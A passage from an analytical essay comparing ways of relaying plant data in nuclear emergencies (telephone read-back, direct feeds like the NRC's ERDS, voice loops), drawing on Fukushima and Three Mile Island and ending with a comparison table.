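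NRC staff face the same difficulty with ERDS. A quality tag helps if the plant's software can detect the fault, but Fukushima's water gauges gave believable readings after their pipes had lost water. The NRC's library has a field for whether a level gauge relies on a water-filled pipe, so a viewer could have learned of that weakness there, but not that the water had boiled away. Raw evidence can also fail to convey the most important fact, as Cruise's frozen video did. People may be less likely to question a precise figure on a screen than a hesitant voice, for the same reasons that they trust automated aids.

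Defenders of direct links can reply that operators often don't know that an instrument is wrong either. Local knowledge can even mislead them, as it did when the crew at Three Mile Island discounted the temperature of the drain pipe. An outsider who only compared the reading with the written procedure might have taken it more seriously. This is a good argument for giving outsiders the data, but it doesn't justify dropping the call to the operator, who can answer questions that the data leave open.

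### Interference from a distance

Live readings may also tempt headquarters staff to run the plant themselves. They may see a pressure rise and order a valve opened without knowing that the valve is stuck or that a crew is working beside it. Even if they give no orders, they may ask the operators to explain every change on the screen.

ERDS has some protection against this kind of interference. It lets the NRC receive readings but not control equipment, and the NRC stated in 1989 that the feed would not change its role in an emergency. The early tests also found that phone traffic fell. But the NRC had less reason than the plants to look for interference, and formal limits on its role may not restrain officials who are frightened by the readings.

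At Fukushima, officials interfered even though they lacked a good data feed. According to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, TEPCO sent several employees to the Tokyo emergency centre of NISA, the nuclear regulator, and they phoned TEPCO's head office for answers. NISA kept demanding accurate information faster. Its advice was often out of date by the time NISA gave it, and many of its instructions were for steps the plant had already taken or was about to take. Better data would probably have prevented some of these instructions.

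TEPCO's head office was already following events at the plant through its videoconferencing system. Staff from the regulator, NISA, at a centre near the plant could use the system from before dawn on 12 March, but almost nobody at NISA's centre in Tokyo realised it was available. NISA did not install terminals until 31 March. Emergency plans therefore need to list the available channels and who may join them.

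The video link could not have helped with every question, because a faster link or a larger audience makes no difference when the person at the other end does not have the answer yet. When NISA repeatedly asked about preparations to release pressure from Unit 1, even Yoshida, the site superintendent, needed time to find out what workers were doing.

### When the feed fails with the plant

Japan had a system similar to ERDS, called the Emergency Response Support System. It sent temperatures, pressures and other readings to the government, which could use them to forecast the spread of radioactive fallout. According to Asahi Shimbun's 2012 newspaper report *NISA*, the feed from Fukushima Daiichi stopped at 2:47 p.m. on 11 March 2011, when the earthquake cut the plant's power. Nobody had connected the backup battery. NISA thought connecting it could have provided another 50 minutes of data before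 the tsunami disabled the whole system.

The battery's cable had been too short. NISA said TEPCO had left the equipment unconnected because it did not consider the job urgent. TEPCO said the cable was too short because a government inspector had given it the wrong location for a network switch, and that it had told the inspector before using the ordinary power supply instead. On either account, people at the plant knew about the problem months before the earthquake.

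The lost 50 minutes probably mattered less than the newspaper headline suggested. TEPCO later estimated that the water in Unit 1 fell to the top of the fuel at around 5:46 p.m., about two hours after the tsunami. TEPCO had an interest in playing down the loss, but if its timing is roughly right, the battery would have supplied readings only from before the fuel was exposed. Losing the feed for the rest of the evening was more serious. The news agency Trend reported a claim that the missing data had probably delayed the evacuation order. This came from an anonymous source through two other news agencies, so it is weak evidence that there was a delay or of how long it lasted.

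An accident can disable the feed just when people need it. A link that passes 99% of its routine tests could still fail in half of the accidents that cut the plant's power, because the tests usually take place while the power is on. A fair test would run the link on its backup supply. The NRC has a second data centre that takes over if its main one fails, but that protects only the receiving end. In 1989, the NRC did not require plants to install spare equipment for ERDS and promised only that the feed would be as reliable as the computers they already had.

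A broken feed is easy to notice if the software shows that no data is arriving, whereas an operator who is wrong about a valve may sound just as confident as one who is right. When the feed fails, people can switch to the telephone, but that has weaknesses too. After the earthquake in Japan, heavy communications traffic made it hard to send faxes, and security rules generally prevented officials from using mobile phones in the basement of the Prime Minister's office. Keeping both a feed and a telephone is safer than relying on either, provided that they do not share a power supply or cable.

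### Combining the remedies

A direct feed from Tank 4 could have shown the emergency director 8.2 bar at 14:00 and a new reading every 15 seconds. The readings would still have been 0.2 bar too low, but the director would have seen the pressure rising long before sending the crew. If the director could also have listened to the control room, they could have heard that the cooling had failed. The operator could have objected when someone called the tank "stable" if they had been listening to the director's channel.

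The best arrangement is therefore to send the numbers by machine and let people explain them on a channel that others can hear. It costs more than a telephone and takes practice, so a small site might reasonably start with a printed form and read-back. The table compares what each method does to the main kinds of distortion:

| Problem | Phone call with read-back | Direct data link | Voice loops |
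|---|---|---|---|
| Altered value | Removes many mishearings; leaves misread gauges | Removes spoken errors; leaves faults in gauges and software | Removes errors that a listener notices and corrects |
| Omission | Leaves out whatever the speaker forgets | Removes gaps in the listed readings; leaves out plans and actions | Removes some gaps, because listeners can follow the details |
| Loss of context | Leaves it unless the listener asks | Removes missing times and units; adds the loss of the operator's knowledge | Removes much of it for trained listeners; may add confusion for outsiders |
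| Delay | Leaves the wait for each relay; adds time for read-back | Removes most of it once the feed is on | Removes the wait for a relay; leaves the time needed for diagnosis |
| Added certainty | Leaves it | Removes relays' conclusions; may add too much trust in exact figures | Leaves it in summaries, but lets listeners hear the doubts |
| One source counted twice | Leaves it unless callers name the source | Leaves it if two screens share a gauge | Removes it when people hear the original report and recognise it later |
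| Loss of the channel | Leaves the risk of busy or broken lines | Adds a feed that can lose power with the plant | Leaves the risk of equipment failure; adds a need for people to be listening |
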